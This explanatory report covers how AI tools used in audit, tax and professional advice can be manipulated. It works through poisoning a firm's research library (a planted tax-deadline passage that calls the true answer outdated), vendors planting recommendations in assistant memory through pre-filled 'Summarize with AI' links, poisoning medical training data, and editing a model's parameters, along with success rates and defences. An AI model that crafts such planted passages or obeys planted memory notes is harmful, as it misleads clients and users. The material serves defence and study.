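Feedback from auditors mostly helped the detector find more anomalies of the types it already found. On a public artificial ledger with eight types of anomaly, feedback raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40 to 68, but the average number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Anomalies that involve the relationship between entries almost never appeared among the first 1,000 results.

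Language models may eventually help with those relationships, because they can read explanations and contracts as well as figures. However, *AuditFraudBench* (June 2026) found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models still had limited ability to detect frauds taken from real enforcement cases.

### Checking a false invoice against outside records

In the earlier example, a contractor charges $4,000 for three days. A finance manager could invent an invoice for $8,000 and six days, write a purchase order and a work report to match, and pay the money into their own bank account. The company's files would then be consistent with one another because the manager wrote the false parts of all of them.

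| Check | Who holds the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The amount fits the number of days | Company | Passes, with E = 0 |
| The amount is below the $25,000 approval limit | Company | Passes |
| The purchase order and work report match | Company | Passes |
| $8,000 left the bank on the recorded date | Bank | Passes |
| The money went to the contractor's account | Bank and contractor | Fails |
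| The contractor's bills for the year match the ledger | Contractor | Fails: $44,000 against $52,000 |

The bank record helps only if the auditor checks who received the money, since the amount and date are correct. To do this, the auditor needs to get the real account number directly from the contractor. The auditor should not rely on the company's supplier list or send the enquiry to an address printed on the suspect invoice, because the manager may have changed either one.

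The first three checks add little because false invoices pass them almost as often as genuine ones. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is false. Genuine invoices pass the company's internal checks 98% of the time, and false ones pass 95% of the time because the forger designed them to. An invoice that passes still has about a 1 in 1,030 chance of being false. If the auditor instead asks the contractor, and contractors confirm 95% of genuine invoices but only 2% of false ones, a confirmation lowers the chance to about 1 in 47,000.

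More internal documents would barely change the first result, since the manager can forge a fourth document as easily as a third. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. An AI tool that compares a thousand documents from one source may therefore be no harder to deceive than the simple check of amount against days, even if its report looks impressive.

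A failed confirmation does not prove fraud. With the same figures, only about 2% of unconfirmed invoices would be false, because contractors also reply late or make bookkeeping mistakes. The auditor has to find out why the records differ. A contractor may also confirm a false invoice if it is working with the manager or is a shell company the manager owns. The auditor would then need evidence from somebody else, such as the staff who use the machine that the contractor supposedly repaired.

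Auditors cannot confirm 280,000 postings one at a time. Comparing yearly totals takes less work, because one statement from the contractor covers all its invoices and still reveals the missing $8,000. Auditors can also confirm a random sample of the entries that the AI tool did not flag. If 50 of 10,000 unflagged invoices are false, a sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of including at least one, even if the false invoices look ordinary.

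## Planted passages in a firm's research library

When a tax adviser asks an AI tool about a filing deadline, the tool usually draws its answer from the firm's own research library. Someone who can add a passage to that library may be able to choose the tool's answer to a particular question. Attackers can also plant false entries in the tool's memory or training data, but the library is often easier to reach because many employees add documents to it as part of their work.

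### How the tool selects its passages

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the library's documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the tool works in this order:

1. It turns the question into a vector.
2. It calculates how similar that vector is to the vector of every passage in the library.
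3. It selects the passages with the highest scores, often the top five.
4. It gives those passages and the question to the language model, which writes an answer from them.

A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in the same position in two vectors and adds the results. The search model in several of the experiments described below uses vectors of 768 numbers. Suppose instead that a vector has only two numbers, one measuring how much the text concerns deadlines and the other how much it concerns company tax returns.

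Under a rule invented for this example, a company must file its tax return within nine months of its year end. An accountant asks the tool about a client whose year ended on 31 March, so the right answer is 31 December. Someone has planted a passage in the library stating that the tax authority has extended the deadline to twelve months. The question's vector is (0.9, 0.4).

| Passage | Vector | Score | Filing date it supports |
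|---|---|---|---|
| Planted notice of an extension | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.97 | 31 March |
| Official guidance on filing | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.93 | 31 December |
| Memo on late-filing penalties | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.83 | None |
| Statute on what a return must contain | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.77 | None |
| Guide to paying the tax bill | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.70 | None |
| Memo on research relief | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.45 | None |

The official guidance, for example, scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.93. The tool leaves out the memo on research relief and gives the model the other five passages. Two of them contain a filing limit, and the planted one describes nine months as the old rule, which appears to explain the conflict. Someone with only these five passages would probably choose 31 March too. A client who followed that advice could file three months late.

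### A false answer with a working citation

The tool might cite "Filing Notice 12" for the new date, and the link would work because the planted passage is in the library under that title. Software that checks whether citations match their sources would find nothing wrong. As with the altered limit on research relief, the accountant would discover the problem only by checking a source outside the firm's library, in this case the tax authority's website.

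In one experiment in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues planted a passage about the number of episodes in the fourth season of the television drama *Chicago Fire*. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for this way of answering questions.) The passage mentioned the correct figure of 23 but added a false claim that later studio records confirmed 24. It also dated the original records to January 2013, more than two years before the season began. A person might have noticed this, but the model answered 24 and cited the planted passage as "Document 1".

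### The two conditions for a successful attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for an attack of this kind. The search must return the planted passage for the target question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer, even if its own knowledge or the other passages contradict it. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, if retrieved)

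In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the search returned the planted passage for 97% of questions, and the model gave the false answer in 84.5% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 82%.

Zou and colleagues also tested passages that met only one condition. When they planted only copies of the question, the search returned them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. When they planted false statements without the question, the search returned about half of them, and the attack succeeded for 69% of questions. Putting the question in front of the false statement raised success to 97%. An attacker can therefore get a passage retrieved without knowing anything about the search software if they can guess roughly what users will ask, which is easy for clients' questions about tax deadlines.

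A model has often learned the true answer in training, but it can still adopt the false one because firms want it to follow retrieved passages over what it learned. They add retrieval because the model's knowledge goes out of date, and a tax tool that rejected every change in the law since its training would be useless. It is hard to train the model to resist the attack without weakening this behaviour.

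The attacker also needs a way to add a passage. Zou and colleagues mention insiders at companies with private libraries, and people who edit Wikipedia or publish web pages that a tool may collect. If a firm's library includes partners' past advice, as the one used by KPMG's TaxBot does, a false memo would be one of thousands of documents.

### From five planted passages to one

In the 2024 experiments, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each question. GPT-4 wrote them, usually in one to three attempts. The search also returned five passages, so the planted ones could fill all five places and leave the model with no true evidence.

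*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to one passage per question. The passage described the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current, which gave the model a reason to disregard the true passages beside it. On one set of questions, the attack succeeded 85% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the version of the attack. The 2024 method, also given only one passage and no access to the search model, succeeded 52% to 69% of the time on the same questions.

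*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested planted passages on models that checked claims about general knowledge, health, science and climate. The attacker had to overcome genuine evidence, which the search returned along with the planted text. They could not see the tool's sources, so they collected similar evidence from the web and wrote passages to counter it.

Three groups published single-passage attacks in 2026. In *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), the attacker has the search model's parameters and uses them to reword an ordinary passage so that the search still returns it after the attacker adds a false claim. In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the passage claims that the answer has changed and supports this with invented events and a list of institutions that supposedly accepted the new answer. In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker questions the tool beforehand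 to learn which sources it treats as reliable.

Every attacker in the table below knew the target question in advance.

| Experiment | Library | Models | Planted passages per question | Attacker's other knowledge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2024 | Three public collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages | Google's PaLM 2 | 5 | None of the search software or model | 97%, 99% and 91% |
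| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Collections for the same three sets of questions | Four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 1 | The correct answer | 84% to 98% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Four fact-checking collections | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | 1 to 5 | Similar evidence from the web | 43% to 58% with one, 73% to 85% with five |
| Qian, 2026 | 361,000 and 8.8 million passages | Llama 2 7B | 1 | The search model's parameters | 57.5% and 54.8% |
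| Lu and colleagues, 2026 | About 120, 200 and 9,139 passages | Four small models | 1 | None of the search software or model | 61% to 91% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | The full collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | The tool's replies to six questions | 82%, 82% and 40% |

These rates do not show which attack is strongest, because the experiments had different designs. The 2024 attack achieved 97% with five passages when the researchers counted any reply that contained the false answer, but 48.2% in Qian's test, which allowed one passage and used GPT-4 to judge whether the reply endorsed the false answer. The size of the library also matters. Lu and colleagues put 100 planted passages into a library with only about 120 genuine ones, so nearly half of it was false. They also tried a library of 100,000 passages, but only for one set of questions.

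Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered. On one set of questions, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the planted passage acknowledged the old answer before replacing it, and 60% when it left the old answer out. Questioning the tool beforehand had no clear benefit, so an attacker might do nearly as well without using the tool first. Using a larger model gave little protection. The attack succeeded against Llama 3 70B in 74%, 81% and 50% of cases on the three question sets.

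The damage was also narrow. After planting 100 passages in the library, the researchers asked 100 unrelated questions, and the search returned none of the planted passages. Ordinary test questions could therefore miss a planted passage, just as they could miss a backdoor.

None of these researchers tested a commercial legal or tax library, or the leading models of late 2026. Most of the questions had short factual answers that a model might have learned in training. A firm's tool could be easier to deceive about an obscure relief that only one memo discusses than about a well-known deadline that many documents repeat, because the model would know little about the relief and would have no competing passage.

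### Misleading law given directly to a model

*J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on legal questions by putting misleading text straight into the prompt rather than planting it in a library, so the search played no part. The experiment therefore tests a related weakness, how easily a model abandons a correct legal conclusion when it reads something that points to a wrong one.

Each question gave the facts of a Chinese criminal case and four possible crimes. Legal experts had chosen the three wrong ones because people easily confuse them with the correct one. In a case about a factory fire, for example, the right answer was negligently causing a serious accident, and a wrong one was arson. The researchers then added material to the prompt without changing the facts of the case. They tested five models, all now old.

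| Model | Accuracy with no addition | With the statute for a wrong crime | With the statute for the right crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farui, a legal model | 84.9% | 82.4% | 88.8% |
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 72.8% | 84.0% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 65.2% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, adapted to Chinese | 67.9% | 47.1% | 83.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.1% | 62.5% | 79.8% |

The right statute helped every model and the wrong one harmed every model. Farui resisted the wrong statute best, but it was much more vulnerable to opinions. A sentence stating that a schoolchild thought the defendant had committed one of the wrong crimes cut its accuracy to 74.3%. The same opinion from a lawyer or a judge cut it to 66.0% in one version and 55.5% in the other. (The paper's description of the test swaps the wording for the two professions, so it is unclear which had the greater effect.)

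A false memo with a senior partner's name on it might influence a model in a similar way, though Hu and colleagues did not test this. In their experiment, the facts of the case were enough to identify the right crime. A model can't check a filing deadline this way, because a client's facts don't show whether the law has changed.

### Approving sources before the tool can use them

A firm can try to keep false passages out of the library. Before a document becomes searchable, a named person confirms where it came from, and the system adds a digital signature to the approved version. The search then ignores anything without a valid signature. Zhao and colleagues recommend signatures that verify a document's origin but did not test them.

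Approval would stop the planted notice in the tax example if the reviewer looked for it on the tax authority's website and found nothing, but not if the reviewer only read it and thought it looked genuine. In Qian's small study of 150 passages, reviewers judged that 78% of the passages from the new attack would probably survive a review, compared with 12% for an older attack that produced garbled text. Fluent writing is therefore weak evidence that a passage is genuine. Approval also fails if an insider can approve their own documents.

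Automatic filters have the same difficulty with fluent text. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to look for attacks. It caught 95% of attacks that contained an instruction to the model and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases. When they tested it on their own attacks, which contained false statements instead of instructions, it caught only 10% and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless cases, so it flagged harmless material at twice the rate of planted material.

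Rewriting the retrieved passages before the model reads them can remove strange wording, but it leaves false claims in place. Zhao and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded against this defence in 63%, 77% and 39% of cases on the three sets of questions. Another defence is to have the model explain how the passages support its answer. With that defence, the attack succeeded in 71%, 75% and 50% of cases, and the last figure was higher than with no defence.

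Defences work better in combination. Qian combined changes to the search with a method that limits how much any one passage can influence the answer. The attacks' success rate fell from 57.5% to 25.6%, but the tool took six times as long to answer. That delay might be acceptable for a formal opinion, but probably not for routine questions.

### When a majority of passages is wrong

Another defence is to have the model answer the question from each passage separately. Software then combines the answers by looking for agreement, so that no single passage can decide the result. When Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this, their attack's success rate fell from 82% to 43% on one set of questions, from 82% to 39% on another and from 40% to 20% on the third. They did not measure how the defence affected the tool's accuracy on ordinary questions.

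Suppose the tool takes a majority vote among the retrieved passages that answer the question. If t passages support the true answer and m support the attacker's answer, the tool answers correctly only when t is greater than m. In the tax example, only the official guidance gives the true deadline, so one planted passage is enough to tie the vote.

| Situation | Passages for 31 December | Passages for 31 March | Result of the vote |
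|---|---|---|---|
| One planted passage, as in the example | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| The attacker plants a second passage | 1 | 2 | 31 March, which is wrong |
| The attacker plants five high-scoring passages | 0 | 5 | 31 March, which is wrong |
| The library has three genuine passages on the deadline | 3 | 1 | 31 December, which is right |
| The deadline really changes, and three old passages remain | 3 | 1 | 31 December, which is now wrong |

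Zhang and colleagues examined the top five passages retrieved for 50 ordinary questions when there was no attack. For most questions, fewer than three passages supported the correct answer, so two planted passages would at least tie the vote. An attacker who plants five can also push the true passages out of the top five, as in the third row of the table.

Adding more true passages gives limited protection when the model reads all the passages together. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of the 2024 attack from 69% to 14%, but that of their own attack only from 97% to 80%. If a planted passage describes the true answer as outdated, that description also applies to every extra passage that repeats the answer. Wu and colleagues found that planting more passages helped the attacker even when the search returned ten passages, some of them genuine evidence. On health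 claims, the success rate against Llama 3.3 rose from 43% with one planted passage to 76% with five.

The last row of the table is a particular problem for legal and tax work. When a deadline really changes, there may be one new notice and many old memos, which looks like an attack. A tool that always follows the majority would ignore new law until the firm had updated most of its library. Comparing the passages with the model's own knowledge cut the success of the attack by Zhao and colleagues to 30%, 46% and 21%, but that knowledge may also be out of date on the law.

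Counting passages also treats copies as independent evidence. Three memos that repeat the same notice provide no more evidence than the notice alone, just as extra internal documents added little to the check on a false invoice. For questions of law, giving priority to the official text makes more sense than counting passages. If a memo or notice reports a change that the official text does not contain, the tool can show both dates and tell the accountant to check. This would catch the planted extension without blocking a real one, provided the firm gets the official text directly from the authority and keeps it up to date.

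### Tracing an answer to the words that caused it

If a planted passage gets into the library, software may still detect its influence. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TRACE, which measures how strongly each word in a retrieved passage pushes the model towards giving an answer, before the model answers. In a setting that balances detection against false alarms, TRACE looks for a word or phrase that is among the most influential in at least four of the five retrieved passages. It then repeats the measurement with that word or phrase as the expected answer, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in at least three passages.

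In tests against the 2024 attack, with five planted passages per question, TRACE's balanced setting caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of harmless questions. The false alarm rate was 39% on 17 harmless questions where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. The sample is small, but the result is discouraging for legal research, where good sources usually agree.

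TRACE is also poorly suited to the newer attacks, since the false answer from a single planted passage is unlikely to appear in four passages. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a firm normally lacks when it uses a commercial model over the internet. RAGForensics, an older method that Chen and colleagues included for comparison, uses a language model to find the passages behind a suspect answer. In their tests it caught 85% to 99% of attacks, but it can be used only after someone has doubted the answer.

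Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, also start from a reported wrong answer but look for the exact words responsible. Their method needs a log of the question, the answer and the passages the model received. Software hides a short piece of one passage, runs the question again with everything else unchanged, and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. In the tax example, hiding the sentence about the extension would change the answer from 31 March back to 31 December. If someone has added one false sentence to a genuine memo, the firm can then remove that sentence and keep the memo.

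The test identifies the cause of an answer, but it can't establish that the answer is false. Hiding a genuine notice of an extension would also change the date, so the accountant still has to check with the tax authority. Hiding one passage at a time can miss an attack that uses two, because the one left visible may be enough to produce the wrong answer. The software would have to hide both at once.

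The same logs show which other answers used the false passage, so the firm can revisit that advice, as it could after finding an altered prompt.

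## Companies that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory

Planting a passage in a firm's research library requires a way to add documents to it, but a vendor may be able to plant a recommendation in an AI assistant's memory by getting one employee to click a link. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that 31 companies were trying this. Their links, typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", also included a request that the reader's assistant remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

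### How an assistant saves facts between conversations

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Software around the model creates the memory by saving short notes, such as "prefers bullet points" or "works mainly for manufacturers", and adding them to the text the model receives later. With m for the saved notes, the earlier formula becomes

y = f(q, θ, s, r, m)

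The notes are ordinary text, so the model has no reliable way to identify who wrote them. If a note records that the user trusts a certain supplier, the model will probably treat this as the user's own preference.

Users can tell an assistant to save something, but it also saves notes unprompted. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that fewer than 5% followed a direct command from the user. Microsoft Copilot shows "Memory updated" under a reply when it saves a note, a signal Microsoft calls "subtle". Many users therefore won't know everything their assistant has stored.

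### How a link can add a note

Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt in the web address. Clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already in the input box. A website can use such a link to offer a one-click summary of an article. The companies in Microsoft's study added a second request telling the assistant to remember the company as an authority in future conversations. The reader gets the summary and has little reason to look at the rest of the prompt.

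This text reaches the model as the user's own message, unlike white text in a court filing, which is part of a document. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents may therefore do little to stop this kind of tampering, since asking an assistant to remember something is a normal request.

If the assistant automatically submits the prompt contained in a link, one click is enough to plant the recommendation. ChatGPT used to submit such prompts automatically, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), by the security company Tenable. Tenable reported the problem in April 2025 and found that it persisted after OpenAI's first fix. In July, OpenAI said it had added protections that use the browser's information about where a link came from. An assistant that waits for the user to press "send" at least gives them a chance to read the prompt.

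### What Microsoft counted

The researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The 31 companies were all real businesses, from 14 industries including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples were requests to remember a website as a good source, but the most aggressive prompts put a product's marketing copy into memory.

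Companies need little skill to plant these recommendations. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, which provides code for the buttons, and AI Share URL Creator, a web page that generates the links. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* promotes the method as a way to get a brand "added to AI conversation history".

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the request, or how often a saved note changed any advice. It said only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It also did not say how many links it reviewed, so the share that contained such prompts is unknown. The true number of companies is probably higher than 31, because Microsoft reviewed email and would have missed buttons on pages that nobody emailed.

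A link changes advice only if several things happen in turn:

P(changed advice) = P(click) × P(saved, if clicked) × P(used, if saved) × P(changes the advice, if used)

Suppose 100,000 people see a button and 1% click it. Assistants save the note for half of those 1,000 people, and a tenth of those 500 later ask a question that leads the assistant to use it. If the note changes one answer in five, the vendor gains ten recommendations. They would be worth little to a recipe site but a great deal to a company selling multimillion-dollar contracts.

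There are few published figures on how often people click AI buttons. On one well-known food blog, readers clicked the button for summarising a recipe 745 times and the one for substituting ingredients 5,416 times, according to Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*. Those figures count ordinary use of the buttons, not how many clicks left a note in an assistant's memory.

### The finance chief and the cloud supplier

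Microsoft illustrates the danger with a fictional case. A company's finance chief clicks "Summarize with AI" on a blog post, and the link plants a claim in the assistant's memory that Relecloud, an invented company, is the best cloud provider for large businesses. Weeks later, the finance chief has forgotten the click and asks the assistant to research cloud suppliers. It strongly recommends Relecloud, and the finance chief's company commits millions to a multi-year contract.

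Microsoft does not say what the assistant's analysis contained, but every statement in it could be true. Suppose the company is choosing between Relecloud and one rival, and cares more about cost than about short interruptions to its service. The facts below are invented, but all are true within the example.

| Fact | Answer without the note | Answer with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Relecloud costs $4.2 million over three years, and the rival costs $3.5 million | Main point | Minor point |
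| Relecloud is out of service for two hours a year, and the rival for five | Minor point | Main point |
| Relecloud charges $400,000 for leaving early, and the rival charges nothing | Minor point | Absent |
| Recommendation | The rival | Relecloud |

By choosing Relecloud, the company pays $700,000 more to avoid nine hours of interruption over three years, or about $78,000 an hour. The recommendation is wrong for this company, though a stock exchange might gladly pay that much. Somebody who checked each statement against the suppliers' price lists would find no error.

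### Why this resembles an undisclosed conflict of interest

A consultant who secretly takes a commission from Relecloud could write the same answer using only true statements. The client would still have a serious complaint, because someone with a stake in the sale had influenced which facts the advice emphasised. A client who is told about a commission can treat the recommendation with more caution or ask somebody else. A client whose adviser doesn't know about a planted note loses that chance, because the adviser cannot disclose it. The adviser also gains nothing from the sale, so the two cases are similar in their effect on the client but not in the adviser's motives.

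Models do not reliably correct for commercial bias. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested situations where the company behind an assistant earns money from sponsored products. Most of the models put the company's interests ahead of the user's in many of these situations. For example, 83% of the time Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. Authorised sponsorship is not tampering, but a recommendation planted in an assistant's memory also sets a vendor's interest against the user's. Newer models may do better.

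Some marketers think it is unfair to compare this practice to an attack. Casey Markee, who advises food bloggers and wrote the Search Engine Land article, argues that a visible prompt the user chooses to run is more like a bookmark, and that the note it saves in the assistant's memory affects only that user. Markee agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive.

This defence is reasonable for a button labelled "Save this site to ChatGPT", because someone who clicks it has agreed to the change, but it is poor for a button labelled "Summarize with AI" that also saves an endorsement. Unlike a bookmark, a saved endorsement can alter the answers to later questions. When a professional clicks the button, the effect can reach clients who never saw it.

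### Later measurements

No published study appears to have followed a vendor's link through to a change in professional advice. The best evidence on the last step is *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026), which tested whether a saved preference changes the sources a model cites. Six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the US midterm elections, using the same ten search results for each question. In some runs, their memory contained one sentence naming a publisher the user liked to read.

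That sentence raised the share of answers that had the publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points, depending on whether it leaned left, centre or right. With a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Astra's share rose from 24% to 78%. An irrelevant note about a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the content of the note mattered.

An assistant can sensibly cite a publisher that the user likes if the preference is real, but the same behaviour makes a planted preference effective. Hagar put the notes into memory directly, so the experiment did not measure how often a link would succeed in saving a note. Moving a news source up a list is also a smaller change than recommending a different cloud supplier.

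Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, also measured the saving step, using AI agents that manage a person's email and calendar. The attacker sent an email with a hidden payload, such as a false claim that a colleague's address had changed. The agents stored the planted material about 98% of the time, and it influenced their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The storage rate is so high partly because these agents tend to save every interaction, so an assistant that saves more selectively could have a much lower rate.

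Instructions hidden in ordinary web pages seem much less effective. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,300 of them, roughly 1,500 of which were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, and the rate was about 1% or less when the model received the page with its structure intact. These rates probably understate the risk from pre-filled links, because the model receives a link's text as a message from the user.

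### What the providers have changed

Microsoft says Copilot filters out known attack patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete saved notes. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce earlier attacks, but Microsoft did not say how many still worked. Separating instructions from outside content is of limited use here unless the software also records that a message came from a link. OpenAI's protection against automatic submission suits this problem better because it depends on where the link came from, not on the link's wording.

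Other defences would control what enters memory. The security company Forcepoint proposes storing the source of every note, scoring warning signs such as "from now on" or an unfamiliar vendor, and asking the user to confirm notes that conflict with existing ones, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. With a recorded source, the finance chief could see that the praise for Relecloud came from a link on a blog. Torres and colleagues combined stricter rules for saving notes with a second check when the agent retrieves one. In their tests, this greatly reduced successful attacks and left the agents nearly as useful as before.

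### Inspecting and limiting memory

A firm can search its email, chat messages and browsing records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Microsoft has published queries for this. They will miss prompts with different wording, and a click does not prove that the assistant saved anything. The results are most useful for deciding which employees' assistant memories to inspect first.

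Microsoft advises users to delete any saved note they don't remember creating. But if software saves most notes unprompted, users won't remember creating most of the harmless ones either. Users would do better to ask whether a note favours a product, supplier or source, and whether they can explain why. Searching for company names isn't enough. Hagar added a note that named no publisher but said the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity. With that note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation in 54% of answers, up from 24%.

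The list of saved notes may also be incomplete. According to a notice from Microsoft (2025), Copilot also personalises answers from past conversations, a feature scheduled for general release from mid-September 2026. A user could delete the note about Relecloud and still get answers influenced by the conversation that created it. According to Microsoft's support page, switching memory off doesn't automatically delete what Copilot has already saved. Old notes could therefore return if someone switches it back on. Administrators can turn the feature off for their users, but it is on by default.

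Firms can also keep a separate memory for each client matter. A note saved while a consultant was reading a blog for one client would then not affect advice to another. The separation also helps with confidentiality. Separate memories give less protection when the matter is a choice between suppliers, because the consultant is then most likely to read suppliers' websites and click their buttons. The firm could stop the assistant from saving anything to memory during such work.

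### Repeating a recommendation with memory off

The most direct check is to ask the same question with memory on and memory off, using the same documents and instructions. The assistant's access to past conversations must also be off in the memory-off run. One comparison is not enough, because AI brand recommendations already vary across nearly every query, according to Search Engine Journal.

Suppose an assistant recommends Relecloud in 30% of runs without the note and in 80% with it. If an adviser runs the question once with memory on and once with memory off, there is a 56% chance (0.8 × 0.7) that the assistant will recommend Relecloud only in the run with memory on. If the note had no effect, the chance would still be 21% (0.3 × 0.7). The adviser could easily miss a real effect or see one that isn't there.

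Twenty runs with memory on and twenty with it off give a much clearer answer. If Relecloud comes first in 16 of the runs with memory on and 6 of those with it off, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 comparisons. A firm is unlikely to do this for every question, but forty runs cost little compared with a contract worth millions.

If the recommendations differ widely between runs with memory on and runs with memory off, something in memory is affecting the advice, but it may not have been planted. For example, a genuine note that the client must keep its data in Europe could legitimately change the recommendation. The firm can find the responsible note by removing one at a time and repeating the runs, then ask the user where it came from. Even if the recommendations don't differ, someone may have altered the system prompt or the research library, since both remain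 in use when memory is off.

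## Models altered before a firm buys them

Switching off an assistant's memory doesn't remove what its model learned in training. Someone can build a wrong answer into a model by planting false material in its training data or editing its parameters before a firm gets it. The employee at Two Sigma changed models already in use, so the firm had approved versions to compare them with. A firm that buys an altered model may never have seen a clean version. The most direct experiments on this kind of tampering concern medical advice.

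Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection, much of it copied from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions and answer questions by training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital or law firm may then fine-tune it again on its own documents.

### False medical articles in the training data

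In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on The Pile, a public collection of text used for pretraining. According to TechSpot, they picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write false articles about them. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with these articles in copies of The Pile, then trained models on those copies. The models gave more false information on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

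The researchers then reduced the share of false text to 0.001% of the training data. They replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper that Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*.

TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at this level contained incorrect information. If both figures measure the same thing and 4.8% is a relative increase, an unaltered model would have given such answers about 6.7% of the time, so nearly all the errors would have happened anyway. If the increase was 4.8 percentage points, the unaltered model's rate would have been about 2%, and the false articles roughly tripled it. Either way, more than nine in ten answers had no such errors, and a doctor who tried a few questions would probably have noticed nothing.

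The researchers put the articles directly into the dataset. A real attacker would have to publish them online and hope that a developer's software collected them. According to NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, the team showed how invisible page code could hide a fake article on a website where a crawler might still pick it up. Their example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The experiment used models trained on the altered copies of The Pile, although NYU Langone describes the misinformation as going into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

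The researchers only estimated the cost of attacking the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. They calculated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100. This assumes that the articles must make up a fixed share of the training data, so 20 times as much text requires 20 times as many articles. Later research on backdoors cast doubt on this assumption.

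### Why the test scores did not fall

The poisoned models did about as well as untouched ones on all five medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. To see how this can happen, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and an untouched model answers 800 correctly, including four on vaccines. If poisoning makes it get those four wrong, its score falls from 80% to 79.6%. A test of this length measures accuracy only to within about 2.5 percentage points, so the fall would look like chance. A hospital could find the problem by asking many questions about vaccines, but it would first have to know that somebody had tampered with that subject.

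Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend testing medical models on complex cases as well as exam questions. They expect manipulated reasoning to show more clearly when a model has to plan a patient's treatment over several steps. This is plausible, but it is their judgement and not the result of a test on poisoned models.

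Alber and colleagues failed to repair their poisoned models with different prompts and further training on instructions. They had better results with software that checks the models' answers. It picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the stated relationships with a knowledge graph, a database of validated facts such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the poisoned models.

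The check works because its facts come from outside the model, as the contractor's own records did in the case of the false invoice. If a model's answer states that aspirin is safe for all children, the software can catch the error because the graph includes the known risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. The software would still miss an omitted warning, as would other checks that look only at what an answer states.

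### Editing a fact in the parameters

An attacker can change a model indirectly, by poisoning its training data, or directly, by editing its parameters. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues changed medical facts in finished models by editing about 1.1% of the parameters, all in a single layer.

Part of each layer works roughly like a lookup table. A question about a drug produces a vector k, called a key. The layer multiplies the key by a grid of parameters W, and the result, v = Wk, pushes the model towards a particular answer. Someone who wants a different result v* can replace W with

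W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new grid gives exactly v* for the key k. For a key at right angles to k, the added term is zero, so the layer's output is unchanged. This simplifies the method Han and colleagues used.

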